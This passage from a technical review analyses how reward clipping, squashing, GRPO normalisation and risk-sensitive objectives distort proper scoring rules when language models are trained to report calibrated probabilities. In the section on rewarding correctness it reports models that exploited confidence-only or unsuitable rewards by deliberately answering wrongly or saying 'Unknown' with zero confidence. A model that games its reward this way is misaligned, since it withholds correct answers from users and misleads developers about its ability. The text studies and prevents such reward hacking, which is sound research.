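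With only eleven possible reports, the choice between these repairs hardly matters, and the coarse scale loses more information about beliefs than the clamp does. Under either repair, the best report is 0 for beliefs below about 0.022 and 0.1 for beliefs between about 0.022 and 0.145.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions of the kind used in training, the method cut expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02. It also raised the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.59 to 0.86. Calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. The error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical questions but rose from 0.28 to 0.29 on common-sense questions.

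### Smooth squashing

A smooth curve still reweights the outcomes, even though it has no flat region or kink. By the formula in the previous section, a curve steeper at the higher score leads to exaggeration, and one steeper at the lower score leads to hedging.

Pohlen and colleagues replaced Atari clipping with a version of the signed square root:

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

DQN and its successors learn to estimate the total future reward from each action. Pohlen and colleagues apply h to these estimates instead of to single rewards, and invert it before adding the next reward. They call this procedure a transformed Bellman operator. In their experiments on six games, the agent performed significantly worse without it.

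They prove that the procedure leaves the best actions unchanged when h is linear or the game involves no randomness. Without randomness, each action leads to a known total, and any increasing function keeps the totals in order. When outcomes are random, they prove only that the estimates converge if the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later, is small enough. They add that the estimates may converge to something other than the transformed original values. For their h, the proof requires a discount factor below about 0.02. They trained with 0.999 and acknowledged that the guarantee did not cover this value.

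Neither case covers probability forecasting. A forecast is a single step whose outcome the reporter cannot know, so the procedure maximises the average of h(S) and the reweighting formula applies in full. The table shows the best reports for several combinations.

| Score | Squashing function | Belief 0.60 | Belief 0.75 | Belief 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | plain signed square root | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
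| Log | h | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Log | sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−S)) | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Log | tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic, from −1 to 0 | h | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Quadratic, from 0 to 1 | h | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The last two rows use the same function and, apart from an added constant, the same score. The constant would be harmless without squashing, but with h it determines the direction of the error, because h is steepest at zero. If all scores are negative, the better outcome is nearer zero and gets more weight, so the reporter exaggerates. If all scores are positive, the worse outcome is nearer zero and gets more weight, so she hedges. The S-shaped sigmoid and tanh curves are also steepest at zero, so they follow the same rule. When scores fall on both sides of zero, the direction of the error can vary with the belief, and the developer has to calculate it.

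The first two rows show how much a function's details matter. The 1 inside the square root in h keeps the slope finite at zero, whereas a plain square root becomes infinitely steep there and gives a nearly perfect score enormous weight.

For the sigmoid and the log score there is an exact solution. The squashed score is r/(1 + r), where r is the probability given to what happened, and the best report is

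q = (2 − s)/(1 + s), where s = √[(1 − p)/p],

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Beliefs above 0.8 lead to a report of 1 and beliefs below 0.2 to a report of 0.

Applying tanh to the log score is worse. The result is (r² − 1)/(r² + 1), which is never above r − 1 and equals it when r is 0 or 1. Since r − 1 is the improper linear score minus a constant, the best report is always 0 or 1, as with a clip at −1.

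If a system requires a squashing function, shrinking the scores first reduces the distortion, because each of these curves except the plain square root is almost straight near zero. If the quadratic score is divided by ten before tanh is applied, the best report for a belief of 0.90 is within 0.001 of 0.90.

### Keeping only the sign

The most extreme transformation subtracts a baseline from the score and keeps only the sign, giving a reward of 1 for beating the baseline and −1 for falling short. If the baseline is the score for a report of one half, this works like Liu and Saona's rule that is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the reporter an incentive to be truthful only about which side they consider more likely.

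Moving the baseline doesn't restore the lost information. If the baseline is ln 0.3, any report between 0.3 and 0.7 beats it whichever outcome occurs, so every reporter can earn a certain 1 regardless of belief. If the baseline is ln 0.9, a report beats it only by giving more than 0.9 to the outcome that occurs, so a reporter who believes the probability is 0.6 should report more than 0.9.

### Fitting a score into a limited range

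The simplest way to avoid these problems is to use a score that already fits within the clipping limits. For a yes/no event, the quadratic score −(q − y)² always lies between −1 and 1, so clipping the score to that range has no effect.

Ye and colleagues use a negative Brier score that sums over all outcomes, and they note that it runs from −2 to 0, so clipping at −1 cuts off the lower half of its range. For a yes/no event the score equals −2(q − y)², and clipping it at −1 is equivalent to flooring the ordinary quadratic score at −0.5. The best report is then 0 or 1 for any belief other than one half. Halving the score before clipping avoids this, and so does adding 1. Greenberg gives the version with 1 added, which runs from −1 to 1.

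The log score must be clamped before it can be rescaled to a finite range, but it may be worth the trouble. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it severely penalizes misplaced confidence. For such uses, the clamp should affect only probabilities below the smallest one that matters.

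Rescaling changes the size of the training signal but not the best report. Clamping the log score at a probability of 0.001 and rescaling it to run from −1 to 1 shrinks every difference between scores to 29% of its original size. In a second experiment, on questions with several correct answers, Bani-Harouni and colleagues multiplied the reward by 5 to spread it out.

Another alternative to clipping is to learn the scale during training. Pop-Art, a method from van Hasselt and colleagues, keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the values a system learns from, then subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the spread. At any moment this is a linear change, so it doesn't compress high values more than low ones. They found that Pop-Art could replace clipping in Atari games without reducing overall performance, but it did significantly worse than h when Pohlen and colleagues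 tried it in their own system.

### Rewarding correctness as well

Bounded scores have another advantage when training can change a model's answer as well as its confidence. If the reward depends only on the confidence score, the model can earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the answer first and training only the confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough correctness bonus, like the one in RLCR, prevents the problem with any bounded proper score. No bonus is large enough for the log score, because its penalty for doubting a correct answer has no limit.

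*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition. Under a proper score, a model never gains from choosing a worse answer as long as a correct answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. To see why, let a correct answer with confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one g(c). A model that honestly reports confidence p expects to earn p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Because the score is proper, the slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p), which never falls as p rises. If the slope is not negative at the bottom of the scale, it is not negative anywhere, so choosing an answer less likely to be correct never raises the expected reward.

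Being bounded is neither sufficient nor necessary for this condition. If the bonus is 1 and the quadratic penalty is multiplied by k, the condition holds only for k up to 1. With k = 2, which gives the summed Brier score for a yes/no event, a model that is less than 50% likely to be right scores better on average by deliberately answering wrongly. Tan and colleagues also construct a hybrid, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), that satisfies the condition even though its penalty for confident errors is unlimited.

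They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with each reward. The table gives its accuracy on the hard questions in three data sets: a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, and two collections of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Meets the condition | HotpotQA, modified | DeepMath-103K | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | yes | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
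| Correctness + log score | no | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness + 2 × quadratic | no | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + quadratic (as in RLCR) | yes | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Hybrid | yes | 19.2% | 29.2% | 31.7% |

Without a bonus for correctness, accuracy was close to zero on every data set under both the log and quadratic scores. Some models that had learned to exploit the reward answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Unsuitable rewards varied in how much harm they did, and the doubled quadratic penalty did almost none on BigMath. On the modified HotpotQA questions, the relative loss was greatest on hard questions, where failing deliberately is most advantageous.

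The hybrid's low accuracy on DeepMath-103K shows that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good training. Tan and colleagues say that rewards meeting the condition give largely similar accuracy to rewarding correctness alone, but here the hybrid's accuracy was almost a third lower. This result comes from one model on one data set, so it is weak evidence against unbounded penalties in general.

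A log score can meet the condition if the developer both shrinks and clamps it. With a bonus of 1, a multiplier k on the log score and a clamp at ε, the requirement is

k ≤ 1 / ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

For a clamp at 0.001, this allows a multiplier of at most 0.145. Tan and colleagues tested a multiplier of 0.188, which meets the condition for confidences above 1/203. They suggest clamping confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 in practice. Accuracy on hard questions was 20.9%, 42.6% and 31.4% on the three data sets, about the same as with the correctness reward alone. The RLCR reward needs neither adjustment. It ranges from 0 to 1 for a correct answer and from −1 to 0 for a wrong one, so clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 also leaves it unchanged.

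## Normalising rewards within a group of answers

A clip or a squashing curve changes each score on its own. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, adjusts each score according to the other scores the model earned on the same question. Within one group of answers this change is linear, which is usually harmless, but here the scale depends on how the event turned out, so a strictly proper score can reward exaggeration.

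### How GRPO works

For each forecasting question, a round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each ending in a probability report. The experiments below used between 4 and 16.
2. The training program scores every report against the same outcome.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.
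5. It makes answers with positive results more probable and answers with negative results less probable, in proportion to their size.

The number that comes out of step 4 is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε).

The division puts all questions on a common scale. It does little harm on a mathematics problem with one right answer, because the best answer in the group gets the highest advantage either way, and only the problem's weight relative to other problems changes. But a forecast's effect on training depends on an average over both outcomes, because a report of 0.9 may be the best in its group if the event happens and the worst if it doesn't.

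### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the best report. The mean depends on the outcome, but a reporter can't influence the other answers' scores. Each report's own score is also part of the mean, which multiplies the report's expected advantage by 1 − 1/G in a group of G answers. This factor is the same for every report, so it only makes the training steps slightly smaller. Ye and colleagues prove this for any group of two or more.

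A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average score of the *other* answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that this is the same as subtracting the group mean, up to a constant. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division.

Subtracting the mean is harmless only if each report's reward depends solely on that report and the outcome. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study rewards that break this condition, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. With two answers, both get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it completely. A developer who adds such a bonus to a proper score can't rely on the proof.

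### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose the model's evidence supports a probability of 0.7, and it samples reports of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows each report's quadratic scores and its average advantage across the two outcomes.

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
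| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the honest report has the highest average advantage and 0.9 has the lowest, but the division gives 0.9 the highest. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the differences that penalise overconfidence, which arise when the event doesn't happen, by a factor of about three relative to the differences when it does.

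Ye and colleagues derive the general result, which they call Proposition 2. Let σₖ be the standard deviation, across the reports the model might give, of the score each would earn if outcome k occurred. GRPO then trains the model towards a target in which the probability of outcome k is proportional to

pₖ / (σₖ + ε).

Dividing by the total makes these effective probabilities sum to 1. The result is the reweighting formula for risk attitudes, with 1/(σₖ + ε) in place of marginal utility. The target equals the belief only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome. For the four reports in the table, the target is about 0.87.

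Ye and colleagues also explain why a different proper score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer makes a proper score improper by doubling every score for events that don't happen. The best report for a belief of 0.7 should then fall to 0.54. But doubling all the scores in a group also doubles their standard deviation, so if ε is negligible, every advantage stays the same. GRPO would therefore train the model identically with either score.

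### Why reports run to the extremes

For a yes/no event, the target takes a simple form once the model's reports cluster around some value q. The spread of the scores is then roughly the spread of the reports multiplied by the slope of the score at q. Differentiating Savage's representation gives a slope of G″(q)(1 − q) if the event happens and −G″(q)q if it doesn't. (Turtel and colleagues write two of their scores in an equivalent form, with a weight function in place of G″.) The ratio σ₁/σ₀ is therefore (1 − q)/q, whatever the score, and ignoring ε,

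odds of the target = odds(p) × odds(q).

Suppose the belief p is 0.7 and the model already reports 0.7. The odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 5.44 to 1, or a target of 0.845. A risk-seeking reporter who doubles the log-odds of her belief would also report 0.845, but she would stop there. Under GRPO, the target rises as the reports rise. It is 0.927 when the reports reach 0.845, and 0.967 when they reach 0.927. The reports never reach the target because its log-odds always exceed theirs by logit p.

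Any belief above one half therefore leads to the highest available report, and any belief below one half leads to the lowest. At exactly one half, the target equals the current report, whatever it is, so a mistaken report goes uncorrected.

A report's advantage is roughly the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the group's average report if the event happens, and minus that number if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the average over both outcomes is 2p − 1 times that number, and 2p − 1 is also the slope of the expected linear score. When reports are close together, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards therefore in effect turns every smooth, strictly proper score into the improper linear score.

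Proposition 2 has several assumptions:

- The group is large, and ε is fixed. If ε were much larger than the spread of the scores, the divisor would be almost the same for every outcome and the distortion would disappear. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001 in their experiments, which is far too small for that.
- Every answer in the group rests on the same evidence. In practice, a model that searches for news may read different articles each time.
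- One outcome scores the whole group. This holds for forecasts. It need not hold when a model states confidence in its own answers, because a group can then include both correct and wrong answers.

The target also changes as the model does, so it gives the direction of training at any given moment but doesn't define a single objective for the whole run.

The odds formula also assumes that reports are close together. If they are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no distortion. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated advantages for a true probability of 0.7 in groups of 1,000. With evenly spread reports, the normalised advantages were close to correct. Once the reports gathered around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher reports, and the error grew as the reports became more extreme. Training can therefore move reports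 towards the honest answer at first, then go wrong as they get close to it.

### Groups of two

With only two answers, the drift to the extremes follows without any approximation about the spread of the reports. The mean lies halfway between the two scores and the standard deviation is half their difference, so the advantages are 1 and −1. Gao and colleagues observe that dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example in which rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 become advantages of 1 and −1 in a group of two. Adding two answers with lower rewards changes those advantages to about 1.3 and 0.4.

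Under any strictly proper score for a yes/no event, the higher of two reports scores better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. If the believed probability of the event is p, the higher report's average normalised advantage is therefore p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, however far apart the reports are. With a belief of 0.55, a report of 0.99 gets a higher average advantage than a report of 0.55, no matter how large its loss is when the event doesn't happen.

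### Bereket and Leskovec's experiments

Bereket and Leskovec trained models with the log score using GRPO, GRPO without the division, RLOO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict the expected reward and subtracts this prediction instead of a group mean.

Their first experiment used simulated data, so the true probabilities were known. They assigned 10,000 questions at random to 20 categories, drew a rate for each category uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and drew yes/no answers at those rates. The minimal "language model" had a separate set of adjustable numbers for each category and produced a single token, one of 99 representing the probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99.

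For the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a laboratory study that reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells. Each question asked for the probability that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The model gave four answers to each question. The test questions concerned genes that were not in the training data.

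In the results table, ranking is the chance that a question whose answer was yes got a higher reported probability than one whose answer was no, and accuracy is the share of reports on the correct side of one half.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Ranking, simulated | Ranking, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 75% | 67% |
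| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO ended with a report of 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. The calibration error is about what would be expected from these reports, since rates spread evenly below one half average 0.25, so a report of 0.01 misses them by 0.24 on average, and the same holds for rates above one half. Accuracy is unaffected because the reports stay on the correct side of one half, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the problem.

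The results for the gene data are less extreme and need two qualifications. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO after about 15 passes through the data, as they did the other methods, to see how it would eventually perform. Its reward on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier, so a developer who stopped training at the best point would have got a better model. They also balanced the data so that half the answers were yes, whereas strong effects are rare in reality. A model calibrated on these questions would therefore overestimate the probability of an effect for a gene chosen at random.

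They trained only with the log score. They also simulated the advantages for the quadratic score and found a similar bias. They conjectured that the bias extends to other strictly proper scores, but left the proof to future work. The slope calculation above supports the conjecture for smooth scores once reports are close together.

### Clipping the policy ratio

GRPO and PPO often make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much, they use policy-ratio clipping, which tracks the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated model to its probability when the model wrote it. In practice, they do this for each token. An answer stops contributing to the update if its advantage is positive and its ratio is already above a limit such as 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is already below a limit such as 0.8.

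Bereket and Leskovec tested whether clipping biases reports. In the simulated experiment, they made ten updates per batch and clipped changes larger than 20%, then repeated this with a limit of 0.1%, which makes clipping very frequent. Calibration error stayed between 0.004 and 0.008 for the three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, and at 0.239 for GRPO. All the gene runs also used clipping.

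Gao and colleagues prove a general result that helps explain this. If the steps are small enough, clipped updates leave a model unchanged on average exactly when unclipped updates would, because at the start of each batch every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. Clipping therefore can't create a new point where the model stops changing on average, or remove an honest one. In their simulations with four possible answers, however, reusing each batch for eight passes made the probabilities slightly too concentrated, with errors adding up to at most 0.074 across the four answers.

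### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, the division can move probability between outcomes or flatten the forecast instead of sharpening it. Ye and colleagues show that it cannot flatten the forecast if the scores are less spread out under the more likely outcomes.

Suppose a model believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Half its reports give the first outcome 0.3 and half give it 0.5, with the rest split equally between the other two. Under the log score, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.255 if the first outcome occurs and 0.168 if either of the others does. The target is then 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35, so the outcome the model considers most likely gets the lowest probability. When the reports differ only in the probability they give the first outcome, the odds formula applies approximately to that outcome against the other two combined, so a probability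 below one half shrinks.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on questions like these. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model, with and without it under each of two rewards, the negative Brier score and the log score with a floor. Everything else in each pair of runs was the same. They tested the model on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with about eight possible outcomes on average. The model forecast each event at several dates, four times per date, which gave 3,188 forecasts per run. The table shows the results after 39 training steps, using the Brier loss summed over all outcomes.

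| Training reward | Divided by standard deviation? | Brier loss | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse under both rewards. The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731 in their main comparison, so training with the division was worse than no training.

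Invalid forecasts get the worst possible score, and they account for about half the difference between the two Brier-trained models. Without them, the two models' losses are about 0.71 and 0.67. Invalid forecasts account for almost none of the difference between the log-trained models, which is still about 0.09 without them.

Ye and colleagues also compared each pair on the forecasts that were valid in both runs, 3,064 for the Brier reward and 3,165 for the log reward. The models trained without the division scored significantly better, but their top-ranked outcome was not correct significantly more often (p = 0.099 and p = 0.114). Most of the loss from the division was in reliability rather than resolution. The models trained with the division were more confident, so the distortion in these runs was towards exaggeration, although the theory allows either direction.

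### Avoiding the distortion

The simplest correction is to omit the division, as Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues did in their main runs. RLOO and PPO also avoid this division. By the same reasoning, a developer who needs to control the size of the updates can divide by any positive number fixed before the outcome is known, such as a constant for the whole run. Giving rewards as chances of winning a fixed prize, a standard remedy for risk aversion, would not help by itself, because the spread of the rewards would still depend on the outcome.

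A penalty for drifting from the original model can also change which report is best because, as Turtel and colleagues note, it trades forecast quality against similarity to that model. Bereket and Leskovec used a very small penalty in all their gene runs, and the three methods without the division were still well calibrated.

Poor calibration after training can have other causes. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model against the actual result failed, which they attribute to the noise in a single result and to training updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past games won from similar positions, and kept the updates from affecting the reasoning.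 The model's calibration then matched the betting market's. This kind of reward should also make the division much less dangerous, because the share of past wins is fixed before the game ends, so for a given position the report closest to that share always has the highest advantage in its group.

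## Risk-sensitive and best-of-several training objectives

Developers sometimes train a model to maximise something other than its average reward, such as the average of its worst results or the best of several attempts. A proper score guarantees that honest reporting is optimal only when the model maximises its average score, so these objectives can distort reports even without clipping or normalisation. The effect depends largely on whether the objective weighs one report's results across the possible outcomes or compares several reports on a question whose outcome is already fixed.

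### Three risk-sensitive objectives

The entropic objective replaces the average reward E[R] with

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)].

The objective is risk seeking if β is positive and risk averse if β is negative, and it approaches the average reward as β approaches 0. Maximising it over a forecast's possible outcomes is the same as maximising exponential utility, so the log-odds rule from earlier applies.

For small β it is roughly E[R] + (β/2)·Var[R], an expansion that Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give for costs. The mean-variance objective uses these two terms directly, as E[R] − λ·Var[R]. For a yes/no event and the quadratic score, the two possible scores differ by 2q − 1, so their variance is p(1 − p)(2q − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

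q = 1/2 + (p − 1/2) / [1 + 4λp(1 − p)].

With λ = 1, a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.64, about the same as under exponential utility with a coefficient of 2. A belief of 0.99 becomes 0.97, compared with 0.94 under exponential utility, because variance does not measure how lopsided a risk is.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of results, where α is called the level. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define it as the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

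b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/α.

At level 1 this is the ordinary average, and as the level falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible result.

Designers choose risk-averse objectives mainly for safety. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that very safe responses can offset rare, severely harmful ones in an average. They therefore train a model on its worst responses and let the user choose the risk level after training. Designers use risk-seeking objectives to stop a model from settling on the first kind of answer that works.

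### CVaR and probability reports

Suppose a model maximises the CVaR of its quadratic score on a yes/no event, meaning the average score over the worst fraction α of results. A report above one half scores worse if the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − p. These cases therefore fill the worst fraction first, making up a share (1 − p)/α of it, or all of it if 1 − p exceeds α. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the same weighting as min(v/α, 1), where v is the cumulative probability counted from the worst result.

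CVaR thus multiplies the weight of the worse outcome by up to 1/α. Among reports above one half, the model does best to report the effective probability 1 − (1 − p)/α, provided that this is itself above one half. The same argument applies below one half with the outcomes swapped, so the best report is

- p/α, if p is below α/2;
- 1 − (1 − p)/α, if p is above 1 − α/2;
- one half, for every belief in between.

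At level 0.5 and a belief of 0.90, the weight of the worse outcome doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and the best report is 0.80. With that report, the worst half of the results averages −0.16, because 10% of all cases score −0.64 and another 40% score −0.04. With an honest report of 0.90, the worst half would average −0.17. For every belief between 0.25 and 0.75, the best report is 0.5.

| Belief | Level 0.9 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.1 |
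|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

These reports depend only on which outcome scores worse, so every strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, including the log score, gives the same table. Scaling up the score or subtracting a constant from it doesn't change the table either.

With several outcomes, the quadratic and log scores both lead to a report of min(pᵢ/α, c) for outcome i, where c is the cap that makes the reports sum to 1. At α = 0.5, beliefs of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become reports of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The first two outcomes get equal reports, although the model's probability for the second is less than a third of that for the first.

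The best report also depends on whether CVaR is applied to each question's score or to the total over many questions. At level 0.5, a model that believes 0.75 on every question should report 0.50 if each question counts separately, but about 0.72 if the objective is the CVaR of its total score on 100 independent questions. The reports differ because good and bad luck largely cancel out in the total.

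*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) ranks all the episodes in a batch by total reward and weights them by rank. For forecasts, this would pool different questions as well as different outcomes. The threshold b in the CVaR formula acts as a ceiling on every score in the batch, so a confident forecast gains nothing by scoring above it. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the CVaR level is 0.5, the best quadratic-score reports are honest between 0.29 and 0.71, and more extreme beliefs are reported as the nearer limit. Applying CVaR to each question separately instead distorts the uncertain forecasts, giving them all the same report.

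### Distributional reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning methods that estimate an action's value estimate its mean return, the average total reward that follows it. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* that the basic version still chooses the action with the highest mean. With accurate estimates it is therefore risk neutral, and a proper score still rewards honest reports.

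Replacing the mean with a risk measure changes the best report. The table gives the best reports when the measure is CVaR over a forecast's outcomes. In longer tasks, minimising risk at each step may not minimise it overall. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model can twice choose between a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. At level 0.1, a single gamble has a CVaR of −10, so a step-by-step method takes the certain loss at the last step. But gambling both times has a CVaR of 79, because two losses in a row are unlikely.

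Some programs store the spread of returns on a fixed grid and move any return below the grid's lowest point up to that point. This puts a floor under the score, so even a model that acts on the mean should report some low beliefs as 0.

*DVPO* (2025) applies the distributional approach to language models. It trains the critic, a second model that predicts rewards, with a loss that adds a CVaR term and a term for high returns. A distorted critic can change the best report if its predictions replace the actual rewards, but not if they only serve as a baseline subtracted from those rewards.

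### Risk over outcomes and risk over samples

A language model can give different reports each time it answers the same question, which adds randomness beyond the uncertainty about the event. During training on resolved questions, each question's outcome is fixed and only the model's sampled reports vary. An objective that measures risk over these samples can have a very different optimum from one that measures risk over outcomes.

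The entropic objective with β = 1 and the log score shows this most clearly, since e^S is then simply the probability given to what happened. If the average runs over outcomes, a model that reports q maximises

ln[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

The expression in brackets is the expected linear score, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless the belief is exactly one half.

Now let the average run over the model's samples for one resolved question, and call the mean of its reports m. If the event happened, the objective equals ln m, and if it didn't, ln(1 − m). Among many questions with the same evidence, the event happens in a share p of them, so training maximises

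p ln m + (1 − p) ln(1 − m).

This is the expected log score of the mean report. It is highest at m = p, however widely the individual reports are spread. A model with a belief of 0.7 is therefore optimal whether it reports 0.7 every time, alternates between 0.5 and 0.9, or reports 1 in 70% of its samples and 0 in the rest. A user who averages many samples gets 0.7 in each case, but a user who reads only one may get a claim of certainty that the model's belief doesn't support.

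Whether the model should randomize its reports depends on β. With the log score and β between 0 and 1, any spread in the reports lowers the objective, so the only optimal policy is to report the honest probability p every time. When β is above 1, the best policy is to report 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

With the quadratic score −(q − y)², β can be larger before it helps to scatter reports. Scattering them slightly around p, with variance v, lowers the average score by v. It also raises the variance of the score within a question to 4p(1 − p)v on average, and the entropic objective rewards this with a bonus of about 2βp(1 − p)v. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the bonus can exceed the drop in average score only if β is above 2. Below that value, larger spreads don't help either. The limit is 1 for the Brier score summed over both outcomes, which is twice as large.

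Risk aversion over samples leaves the honest report optimal under every strictly proper score. A risk-averse measure assigns a spread of results at most their average, and it assigns a certain result its exact value. Giving the honest report every time has the highest average score and no spread between samples, so no other way of reporting can do better. Liu and colleagues take CVaR over the responses to each prompt. If the reward were a proper score for a resolved question, the honest report would therefore be optimal under their objective, apart from the effect of their penalty for drifting from the original model.

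### Risk-seeking GRPO

Ordinary training on mathematics or programming tends to make a model better at solving a problem in one attempt but less varied in its attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is correct. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, try to improve pass@k with a risk-seeking version of GRPO, which they call RS-GRPO. For an answer with reward r, it uses the advantage

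(1/β) × [e^(βr) / (group average of e^(βr)) − 1].

It does not divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the distortion described in the previous section. The group is the model's own answers to one question, so this is an entropic objective over samples.

When answers are either right or wrong, the formula only changes how much each question counts. In *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the formula multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, which is larger when fewer answers are correct. With β = 2, the factor is 2.3 if one answer in sixteen is correct and 0.46 if fifteen are.

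Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with 100 actions, starting the model near a mediocre action worth 0.6. Ordinary training and versions with β below 4 stayed there, while versions with β of 4 or more found the best action, worth 1. They then trained five language models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, and they recommend β = 2. The table shows the average results for three of the models.

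| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@1 | 6.7% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| | pass@32 | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 4.9% | 26.6% | 28.6% |
| | pass@32 | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@1 | 14.8% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
| | pass@32 | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

Across all runs, RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by about 4 percentage points over GRPO. Two of the five models still did no better than their untrained versions when given hundreds of attempts.

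Yu and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and reveal several pieces at a time. Their version, StepRS-GRPO, starts with a larger β and reduces it as more text is revealed. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised the pass@1 of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 9.6%, compared with 3.9% for GRPO. Pass@64 was about 10 points higher than with GRPO. They chose the best checkpoints and schedules using the same evaluation results they report, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

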